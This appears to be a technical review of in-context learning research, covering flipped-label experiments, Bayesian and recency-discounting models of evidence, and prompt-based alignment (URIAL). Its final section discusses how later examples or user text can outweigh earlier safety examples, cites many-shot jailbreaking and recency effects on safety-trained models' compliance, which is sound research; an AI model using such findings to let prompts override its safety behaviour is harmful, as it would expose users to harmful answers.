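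*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* claims that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't learn flipped labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every test. But the rate counts only answers that match both the usual label and the flipped one. These labels always differ, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly.

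The accuracies in the same preprint are more informative. The table lists them as percentages for SST-2, where the usual label counts as correct.

| Model | No demonstrations | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
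| Gemma-3 12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

With eight demonstrations, the base version of Llama gave the flipped label on about 63% of the reviews, even though the prompt's instruction was to give the sentiment in the ordinary sense. Accuracy was still falling between four and eight demonstrations in all five models, so the experiment stopped too early to show where it would level off.

With more than two labels, demonstrations can weaken a model's old rule without establishing the new one, so lower accuracy doesn't mean that the model has learned the new rule. On AG News, where the preprint rotated the four topics, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the usual label 43.9% of the time and the rotated one only 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

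### Splitting the margin in two

Gao and Gao measured both influences on the same scale. They wrote 96 prompts with twelve demonstrations each, covering topic, language, sentiment and the difference between questions and statements. Each prompt had one version with natural labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals, and one with the two words exchanged. In both versions, the correct label is the one that the demonstrations support. If *R* is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and *P* is the part that follows word meaning, then

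$$M_{\text{natural}}=R+P,\qquad M_{\text{flipped}}=R-P$$

Half the sum of the two margins is therefore *R*, and half their difference is *P*. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives

$$R=\frac{5.40+0.35}{2}\approx2.87,\qquad P=\frac{5.40-0.35}{2}\approx2.52$$

With natural labels, the two parts add up to odds of about 220 to 1. With flipped labels, they nearly cancel, leaving odds of 1.4 to 1 for the answer the demonstrations support.

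The split can always be calculated, but its interpretation assumes that demonstrations contribute equally with natural and flipped labels. They may contribute more with natural labels if those labels also make the task easier to recognise. If they contribute 3.4 nats with natural labels and 2.4 with flipped ones, *R* is the average, 2.9, and *P* overstates the effect of word meaning by 0.5 nats.

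The label words seem to change how much demonstrations count. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the same model's margin was 1.62 nats, far below the *R* of 2.87. Gao and Gao found that many more heads help copy a word like "animal" than an arbitrary token, which may explain the difference.

The origin of *P* is less clear. Gao and Gao argue that it comes from outside the reader heads, partly because removing the feed-forward blocks outside the late layers reduced Qwen's margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with arbitrary ones. But both losses are about 70% of the margins before removal (5.40 and 1.62 nats), so this test doesn't show that those blocks matter especially for word meaning.

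### From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Gao and Gao repeated the measurement in four base models from the Qwen3 family. The table gives the results in nats, except for the ratio in the last row.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with "foo" and "bar" | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
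| *R* (demonstrations) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| *P* (word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| *P*/*R* | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Larger models have a stronger preference for the ordinary meaning. *P* grew by a factor of 2.6 from the smallest model to the largest, but *R* grew by a factor of 3.6. The flipped-label margin is the small difference between them, so it can change sign while both grow steadily. This reproduces Wei and colleagues' pattern within one model family, without a sudden jump.

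The flipped answer has a probability of 49% in the smallest model, where the demonstrations and word meaning are about equally strong, and 74% in the largest. Gao and Gao attribute some of the change to brake heads, which hold down *P*, because the total effect of these heads rose from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. A shared upward trend across only four models is weak evidence that the heads caused the change. But Gao and Gao measured each head's effect by removing it, so the heads do oppose word meaning at every size.

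In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, *R* was 7.30 nats and *P* was 6.75, both roughly 2.5 times as large as in the base model. *P*/*R* hardly changed, from 0.88 to 0.92. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model more confident without much changing the relative strength of the two influences. The flipped-label margin, *R* − *P*, was 0.55 nats, slightly higher than the base model's 0.35.

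Flan-PaLM and the instruction-tuned Llama followed flipped labels less than their base versions did, so the effect of instruction tuning probably depends on how developers do it. Gao and Gao had predicted that *P* would rise and *R* would stay the same.

### Whether more examples would be enough

If each demonstration added the same amount to *R* and *P* stayed fixed, *R* would always exceed *P* given enough demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B-Base, twelve demonstrations contribute 2.87 nats, an average of 0.24 each. At that rate, twenty-four would contribute 5.74 nats, and the flipped-label margin would rise from 0.35 to 3.22 nats.

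The reader heads make this unlikely, because they give a nearly fixed share of their attention to the matching labels. If they only average the labels, *R* levels off as the prompt grows. If *R* levels off at 3.5 nats and *P* is 2.5, the margin is 6 nats with natural labels and 1 nat with flipped ones, so the model gives the flipped answer with a probability of only 73%. Kossen and colleagues observed this combination of correct answers and limited confidence. But Gao and Gao measured *R* and *P* only with twelve demonstrations, so we don't know how either changes in a longer prompt.

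Later experiments give a mixed picture:

- Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, flipped "yes" and "no" on a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Gemma-2 27B struggled severely when it had only the demonstrations in its prompt, and did much better after fine-tuning. The task is hard even with the usual labels, so the failure isn't all due to word meaning.
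- The preprint *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running memory instead of attending to it. All the models improved on flipped labels for tasks about understanding a text, and models with attention gained most from additional examples. Improvement alone doesn't show that they came to prefer the flipped answer.
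- In the preprint *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters answered questions about images that contradicted what they had learned to expect. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and the larger models still gained from 16 to 32. The labels were correct, so the models had to trust the image over their expectations, not give a word a new meaning.

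Prompts with hundreds of examples are the most relevant test. Liu cites Agarwal and colleagues (2024) as showing that such prompts can overcome biases, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites the same work as showing that smaller models still have difficulty. Both could be right if the outcome depends on model size.

More examples don't always add much, even when the meanings of the label words don't conflict with them. According to the preprint *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by about 4.7% on data from tables. A model with additional training on such prompts improved by more than 15%, so small gains aren't inherent to long prompts. None of these experiments tests flipped labels with hundreds of examples in a leading 2026 model, and results from smaller models don't establish what such a model would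 do.

Changing the label words may work better than adding examples. At all four sizes of Qwen3, the labels "foo" and "bar" gave a larger margin than flipped words did (2.43 nats compared with 1.05 in the largest model). Someone who wants a model to follow a new convention can avoid much of the conflict by choosing words that don't already mean the opposite.

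## Statistical models of how evidence adds up

Whether more examples can outweigh a label word's ordinary meaning depends on how each new example adds to the evidence from the others. Researchers can study this by writing a simple rule for combining examples and checking how well it predicts a model's answers. A good rule has to account for both the number of examples and their order.

### Inferring a hidden task

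In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022), Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model uses the prompt as evidence about a hidden concept, such as a topic or a labelling rule. In training, the model learns many concepts and how common each one is. The demonstrations make some concepts more probable than others, and the answer is a mixture of what the concepts predict. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a preprint, express this idea as

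$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)\,dc,\qquad p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *c* is a concept. The prior *p*(*c*) is the concept's probability before the prompt, and *p*(*x*|*c*) is the prompt's probability if that concept is correct.

If the demonstrations are independent once the concept is fixed, *p*(*x*|*c*) is a product with one factor per demonstration. The order of the factors doesn't change the product, so this account predicts that the order of the demonstrations doesn't matter. With only two possible concepts, their log odds are the additive baseline with every weight equal to one.

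The mixture also produces the ceiling on the margin described earlier, because even a learner that is certain of the rule assigns some probability to a label being wrong.

Xie and colleagues trained small language models on artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and the language models became able to learn in context. Training a model to predict the next token can thus produce this ability when the theory's conditions hold, though real text may not meet them. Han and colleagues later assumed the same kind of text-generating process in their theorem on kernel regression.

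### A test with invented data

In the earlier example of six complaints and two compliments, a learner with a uniform prior gives the next message a probability of 0.7 of being a complaint. If the next message is a complaint, this probability rises to 8/11, and if it is a compliment, it falls to 7/11. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the original prediction:

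$$0.7\times\tfrac{8}{11}+0.3\times\tfrac{7}{11}=0.7$$

The martingale property is that messages a learner draws from its own predictions shouldn't, on average, change what it predicts, because they contain no new information.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property as a test for exchangeable data, meaning data for which every order of the same observations is equally probable. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a learner's predictions are exchangeable exactly when they have the form of a Bayesian mixture over independent observations. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model that violates that property can't be Bayesian in this sense.

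In the main experiment, the prompt contained 50 zeros and ones, each with a fixed probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of being a one. Each model continued the sequence many times. Falck and colleagues checked whether the average value stayed the same along the continuation, and whether a generated value predicted a later drift. They compared both measures with the range they obtained from an ordinary Bayesian model.

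With 25 generated values, most models stayed within this range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, they left it more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. In a third experiment, with invented patient records in which a symptom raised the probability of a disease from 30% to 70%, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

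The failures on long continuations are the weaker part of the evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it will do so within 100 steps 63% of the time, even if it weighs the original data perfectly. Falck and colleagues recognise this and therefore concentrate on short continuations, where failures are harder to dismiss, although the models tested date from 2020 to 2023.

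A model that passes the test could still have a strong recency bias. Suppose a learner multiplies all its earlier counts by 0.8 before adding each new observation. If its counts sum to *S* and it predicts a one with probability *p*, its average prediction after the next observation is

$$\frac{0.8\,pS+p}{0.8\,S+1}=p$$

This learner has the martingale property, yet shuffling the data changes its predictions. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model gives the examples equal weight, although the test can still show that a model isn't Bayesian.

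A third check is more useful for finding this kind of bias. As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner becomes steadily more certain of the underlying probability, whereas a learner that discounts old data eventually stops improving. Falck and colleagues found that the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to it. Discounting old data would slow improvement, but so would other kinds of inefficient learning.

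### Bayesian on average over orders

Any order effect on exchangeable data is enough to show that a model isn't exactly Bayesian. In a preprint, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this but argue that the more useful question is how much the order effects cost. They measure the cost as extra log loss, the amount by which a model's predictions do worse on average than the Bayesian ones. If *b* is the Bayesian prediction, *q<sub>g</sub>* is the model's prediction for order *g*, and *q̄* is the average of the model's predictions over orders, then

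$$\operatorname{mean}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\Vert\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\Vert\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge0$$

KL(*b*‖*q*), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the expected extra loss from predicting *q* when *b* is correct. The first term on the right-hand side is the error that remains after averaging over orders, and *J* is the additional error from using a single order.

Suppose the Bayesian probability of "bar" is 0.55, and the model gives 0.45 in one order and 0.65 in the other. The average is exactly 0.55, so the first term is zero, and *J* is only about 0.02 nats. But the model answers "foo" in the first order and "bar" in the second. An order effect can therefore add little to the log loss even when it changes the answer, and someone who runs a single prompt gets one of the two predictions, not the average.

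On sequences of 256 independent symbols with two possible values, Qwen2.5-7B did 0.020 bits per prediction worse than the Bayesian rule. Sequences this long can't distinguish Bayesian inference from copying the observed frequencies, because the two give almost the same predictions. Shorter sequences distinguish them better. With four observations and four possible symbols, the model's predictions, averaged over orderings of the observations, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian rule than to the raw frequencies, which give no probability to symbols that haven't appeared yet. Even these averaged predictions were 0.12 bits away from the Bayesian rule, so the model was only approximately Bayesian.

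Averaging a model's predictions over several orders lowered the loss more on some tasks than on others. On 1,200 MMLU exam questions, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over sixteen orders of the eight demonstrations lowered the loss by just 0.0023 nats, with no clear change in accuracy. On questions that came with several passages of evidence, averaging over orders of the passages lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 in Llama-3.1-8B.

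Chlon and colleagues also restarted the position numbers at each demonstration in Qwen2.5-7B. On a prediction task where order carried no information, the variance of the model's predictions across orders fell by a factor of 21. But the loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636 nats, perhaps because the model had never seen such position numbers in training.

### Discounting older evidence

A simple alternative to equal weights is to multiply the evidence by a constant *γ*, between 0 and 1, for each step back from the query:

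$$\text{log-odds}=\text{prior}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-i}e_i$$

The last of the *n* examples keeps its full weight, the one before it has weight *γ*, the one before that *γ*², and so on. If *γ* is one, this is the additive baseline.

Take the prompt with eight examples worth 1.39 nats each, six for "complaint gives bar" and two against, and let *γ* be 0.8. From last to first, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.21. The total depends on where the two dissenters are:

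| Place of the dissenters | Weight for the rule | Weight against | Total | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | 2.36 | 1.80 | 0.78 nats | 2.2 to 1 |
| First two | 3.69 | 0.47 | 4.46 nats | 86 to 1 |

With equal weights, the total is 5.55 nats in both cases. Averaging the discounted totals over all orders would give 2.88 nats, with each example having the same average weight of only 0.52. A model that treats the examples equally on average may therefore still use much less of the evidence than a Bayesian learner would.

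Discounting also limits how much the examples can count together. The sum of the weights is the effective number of examples:

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}<\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 0.8, eight examples count as 4.16, and no prompt can count as more than 5. In a long prompt, the last example has 1 − *γ*, or 20%, of the total weight.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) fitted a discount of this kind to open models. The models read 100 coin flips, with a 75% probability of heads for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. The discount applied to running counts of heads and tails instead of log-odds. At each flip, the procedure multiplied both counts by *γ*, added one to the count for the new result, and predicted heads in proportion to its count. The table gives the best-fitting values of *γ* and the limit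 1/(1 − *γ*) for each.

| Model | *γ* | Greatest effective number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

A learner with the lowest values does little more than repeat the last flip. Gupta and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models generally had lower values than their base versions, which is true of Gemma and Llama but not of Mistral.

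They also conclude that models depart from Bayesian inference mostly because of poor priors, not faulty updating. The priors were certainly poor, since every model favoured heads before seeing any flips, and the base models still did when the prompt stated that the coin was biased towards tails. But a discount as strong as 0.31 is itself a large departure from ordinary Bayesian updating.

Part of this discount may be a sensible response to the experiment, because the coin's bias did change halfway. Two comparisons suggest that *γ* is closer to one when nothing changes. On a fair coin, by a rough calculation, a learner with *γ* = 0.88 would lose about 0.046 bits per prediction, because its estimate would keep following the most recent flips. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.020 bits on Chlon and colleagues' two-symbol sequences, which corresponds to a *γ* of about 0.95. Gao and Gao found that reader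 heads gave the last of twelve labels 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, which corresponds to a *γ* between 0.93 and 0.96 if the increase is spread evenly over the eleven steps. The models and tasks differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The low values also can't apply to labelled demonstrations in general. If *γ* is below 0.5, the last example outweighs all the earlier ones combined, however many there are. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a *γ* of 0.47, would then almost always fail when the last demonstration was wrong. Jiao and colleagues tested this model, among others, with one wrong demonstration. The largest loss in any model was 58 percentage points, from a starting accuracy of at least 82%. The discount seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

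### Learning when order matters

If the discount depends on the task, training might teach a model to ignore order only where it carries no information. Oh and Gobet tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026). They fine-tuned fourteen open models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. The training data contained 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, each written out as text.

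For each choice they wanted to predict, Oh and Gobet put the participant's earlier trials in 50 random orders and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. They did this for two experiments:

- In the odd-one-out task, participants saw three objects and chose the one least like the others. The researchers had drawn each set of three independently and gave no feedback, so the order of the trials carried no information.
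- In the other task, participants chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling produced sequences that could never have occurred in the experiment.

Changing the order hardly affected the fine-tuned models' predictions on the first task, but it did affect them on the second. Oh and Gobet infer that the models had learned which trials were exchangeable.

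The result on the odd-one-out task could also arise because the model ignores the participant's earlier judgements, which would make it perfectly order-invariant. Those judgements are about other objects and may be of little help in predicting the next one. Ruling this out would require showing that removing or changing the earlier trials makes the predictions worse. With only one task of each kind, it is also unclear how widely the pattern holds.

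*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a stronger example from a model trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. In a test on logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two classes, shuffling the data in the prompt ten times barely changed the model's predictions, which stayed close to the ideal learner's. The model could not have predicted so accurately by ignoring the data. Because it has a causal mask, its architecture doesn't guarantee order invariance, so it must have learned this in training.

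### How evidence grows with the number of examples

Bayesian inference predicts a particular curve as a prompt gets longer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived it for examples that all support the same task. In the simplest form, with the right task (+) and one alternative (−), the probability of the right answer after *n* examples is

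$$p_n=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}$$

Here *ρ*<sup>+</sup> and *ρ*<sup>−</sup> are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, and *P*<sup>+</sup> and *P*<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities of the right answer under each task. The constant *K* measures how much of each example's evidence the model uses, as a common weight does in the additive baseline.

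Suppose the right task has a prior of only 0.01, *P*<sup>+</sup> is 0.8, *P*<sup>−</sup> is 0.2 and *K* is 1. The probability of the right answer is then 0.21 with no examples, 0.28 with two, 0.63 with four, 0.79 with six and 0.80 with eight. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. The learner uses the evidence in the same way throughout, and each example adds 1.39 nats to the log-odds of the right task. The probability rises quickly between two and four examples because that is when the total evidence first outweighs the low prior.

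Arora and colleagues compared their formula with three others that have no Bayesian derivation: a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. They first tested the formulas on small models trained on the artificial text that Xie and colleagues had designed. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049, and the power law had the next lowest, 0.062. On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this advantage disappeared, and the average errors of all four formulas, fitted to complete curves, were between 0.160 and 0.168.

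The results from real models are therefore compatible with the Bayesian curve but don't favour it over the alternatives, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian. The fit also can't show whether the examples have equal weights, because the formula assumes that all examples are equivalent and depends only on how many there are.

Other researchers have found that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil and colleagues, 2024), which Bigelow and colleagues cite, showed that a power law describes the effect of very long prompts. If evidence is proportional to *n*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, each new example adds less than the one before, but the total has no upper limit, unlike the total under discounting with a constant *γ*.

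The table compares the rules, using *α* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.8 for illustration. The middle columns show the effective number of examples. The last two show how many examples a prompt needs to outweigh an opposing preference of 6 or 8 nats, if the first example contributes 1.39 nats.

| Rule | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples | To outweigh 6 nats | To outweigh 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
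| Equal weights | 4 | 16 | 64 | 5 | 6 |
| Power law | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 | 34 |
| Discounting | 2.95 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 9 | Never |

The power law and discounting give similar results in short prompts, although discounted evidence is slightly greater up to sixteen examples. They differ when the opposing preference is strong. Under a power law, enough examples will always reverse the answer, but discounted evidence can never exceed 6.93 nats here, so it cannot overcome a preference stronger than that. Evidence is also limited if a reader head gives the labels a fixed share of its attention, but that limit does not depend on recency.

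### Examples and steering in one formula

Bigelow and colleagues extended the power law to cover activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. They built each steering vector by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference. In their theory, demonstrations supply evidence for a concept, and steering changes its prior. The two effects then add up in log-odds:

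$$\text{log-odds}=b+kN^{1-\alpha}+am$$

Here *b* is the log-odds before any demonstrations or steering, *N* is the number of demonstrations, *m* is the strength of the steering, and *k*, *α* and *a* are constants fitted to the model's answers.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say something like that. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer. The prompts included up to 128 demonstrations, all with the persona's answers.

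The formula predicted the probability of the matching answer very well. At steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. They could also calculate the point at which the persona becomes more probable than its opposite:

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{am+b}{k}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. In the illustration with *α* = 0.5, a starting preference of 8 nats against the persona takes 34 demonstrations to overcome. Steering worth 2 nats in the persona's favour reduces the number to 19. The same steering has almost no visible effect far from the crossover, because the model's answer is already nearly certain there.

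High correlations are less surprising here than they would be for individual answers, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted smooth curves with four constants to averages over many prompts. Averaging removes most of the variation from the choice and order of demonstrations. They never mixed demonstrations of different personas, so the results don't show how one dissenting example would count. Steering followed the formula only within a limited range of strengths, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

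These formulas also differ in where confidence levels off. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the evidence keeps growing, so the probability approaches one. In Arora and colleagues' formula, the probability approaches *P*<sup>+</sup>, whatever the prior was. With discounting, the total evidence is limited, so the final probability still depends on the prior.

In the flipped-label experiments of Kossen and colleagues, the models' confidence levelled off at a lower value with flipped labels than with the usual ones, as expected if there is a limit on the evidence. The Bayesian formula could match this only if the model learned the flipped rule as less reliable, with a lower *P*<sup>+</sup>. A power law could match it only if the prompts ended too soon for confidence to catch up. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula also works for financial news with permuted sentiment labels, so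 the limit may not exist in every model, or may lie beyond the prompt lengths they tested.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a model's weights a little in the direction that reduces its error. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that attention layers can carry out similar steps on a temporary model while processing the prompt, leaving the transformer's own weights unchanged.

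The simplest case is a linear model that predicts a label *y* as *w*·*x* and starts with *w* = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over all the examples gives

$$w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

where *η* is the size of the step and *x<sub>q</sub>* is the query. Apart from the constant, this is the lookup formula from the discussion of task vectors, so the order makes no difference. Unlike the weights in kernel regression, its similarity weights can be negative. Suppose that complaints and compliments have opposite vectors, "bar" is 1 and "foo" is −1. A compliment labelled "foo" then supports "bar" for a complaint, as it does in the additive baseline.

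After the first step, the error *y<sub>i</sub>* − *w*·*x<sub>i</sub>* replaces the label, so examples that the temporary model already predicts well have little further influence, and those it predicts poorly have more.

Order matters if the temporary model learns from one example at a time, which a causal mask would make natural. Each update is then

$$w_i=w_{i-1}+\eta\,(y_i-w_{i-1}\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

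If all the inputs are the same vector of length one, this update multiplies the effect of every earlier example by 1 − *η*, which is exactly discounting with *γ* = 1 − *η*. A step size of 0.2 therefore gives the *γ* of 0.8 in the worked example. If the inputs are orthogonal, the new example doesn't change the effect of earlier ones.

According to Arora and colleagues, the evidence for gradient descent comes from models trained from scratch on controlled synthetic data, and other researchers have interpreted such models as Bayesian learners or as using different algorithms for different tasks. Sequential gradient descent could be tested in large models with prompts that begin with a complaint, followed by several examples that are either very similar to it or unrelated. Sequential gradient descent would reduce the first example's weight more when the later examples are similar, whereas plain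 discounting would reduce it equally in both cases.

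## What unequal weighting means for alignment

Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. It usually involves further training, but a developer could also put a few good answers at the start of every prompt without changing the model's weights. Kossen and colleagues doubt this would be reliable. They suggest that the preferences a model has from training may be hard to override with a prompt, and that a user's later input could easily override the prompt.

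They base this on two measurements. With flipped labels, the models' confidence levelled off below its usual value, and when the rule changed mid-prompt, the models leaned towards the newer one. The step from there to alignment is inference, and it needs four further assumptions:

- Written answers respond to examples in the same way as labels do.
- The wanted behaviour conflicts with training about as much as flipped labels do.
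- Models trained on human feedback weigh examples like the models in the study.
- A user's message counts in the same way as a later demonstration.

Kossen and colleagues expected their results to carry over to written answers, but they only measured the probabilities of labels.

### How easily later text wins

The reversal test does not fully support the word "easily". It used equal numbers of earlier and later examples, so it shows which group has more influence when the two are the same size, but not how few later examples would be enough to outweigh the earlier ones.

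The number of later examples needed to outweigh earlier ones depends on how fast an example's weight falls with its distance from the query. Suppose a company starts its prompt with eight formal replies, the user then adds casual ones, and every reply carries the same amount of evidence. With equal weights, it takes nine casual replies to outweigh the eight formal ones. If each step back from the query multiplies the weight by 0.95, it takes six, and if the factor is 0.8, it takes three. The position gradient that Gao and Gao measured in the reader heads corresponds to a factor near 0.95, but it describes attention to labels, so these numbers are only an illustration.

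A preference from training has no position in the prompt, so it doesn't lose weight as the conversation grows. In models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer, good behaviour is itself a preference from training. Its persistence helps protect it against bad examples, while behaviour that exists only in the prompt has no such protection. The first half of Kossen and colleagues' argument is therefore reassuring for RLHF models.

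### Models with further training

Kossen and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned Falcon models but none trained with RLHF. Later measurements suggest that further training leaves much of the pattern intact. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning strengthened the influence of the demonstrations and of word meaning about equally. The mechanism also seems to remain after tuning. When Gao and Gao kept only the 189 heads they had identified in the base model, the instruction-tuned version retained 79% of its margin in favor of the demonstrations.

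An example's position still matters too. Jiao and colleagues found that the damage from a single wrong example varied with its place in the prompt, and two of the four models they tested were instruction-tuned Llama models. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found a strong recency bias in mixed sets of examples. The examples nearest the query had the most influence on whether safety-trained models complied.

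The assumption about human feedback therefore looks reasonable, at least for small and medium-sized open models, but the assumption that good behaviour conflicts with training is more doubtful.

### Alignment with three examples

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried to turn base models into assistants without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three fixed question-and-answer pairs before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. The example answers are friendly, well organised and detailed, and one responds to a morally sensitive request with constructive advice.

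Lin and colleagues tested this on 1,000 requests, 200 of which were attempts to get harmful answers. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200 for safety. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average over all six qualities and the second is the safety score.

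| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model with URIAL | Version with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |

These are large effects for three examples, and they concern written answers, not labels. They don't refute Kossen and colleagues, because the examples mostly didn't have to override what the model had learned. Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its further-trained chat version, one token at a time. The chat version's chosen token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. URIAL seems to select a way of answering that the base model already has, whereas flipped labels require one that contradicts what it has learned.

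But token counts understate the difference in safety. The words that changed most included "cannot", "However" and "sorry", and one such word near the start can determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal. A model could match its aligned version on 95% of tokens and still give the opposite answer to a dangerous request.

It is also unclear how much of the models' safety comes from the examples. With only one example, about renewable energy, Llama-2-70B still scored 4.88 for safety. That example contains nothing about refusing, so the general instructions, which mention harmlessness and refusal, probably account for much of the score. But for the weaker Llama-2-7B, going from three examples to eight, including another on safety, raised the safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 and lowered the scores on the other five qualities.

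### Compared with fine-tuning

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). MT-Bench pairs each question with a follow-up and scores both answers from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned version beat URIAL for seven of nine base models on the first question and for all nine on the follow-up. The table shows the first score and then the follow-up score for five of these models.

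| Base model | With URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 5.31 | 8.27 / 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

Lin and colleagues' original study included both exceptions on the first question, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B. For newer models, three examples clearly weren't enough.

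Some of URIAL's success also came from the text-generation settings. With Lin and colleagues' settings, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on the first question without any prompt, so URIAL added only 0.70 points.

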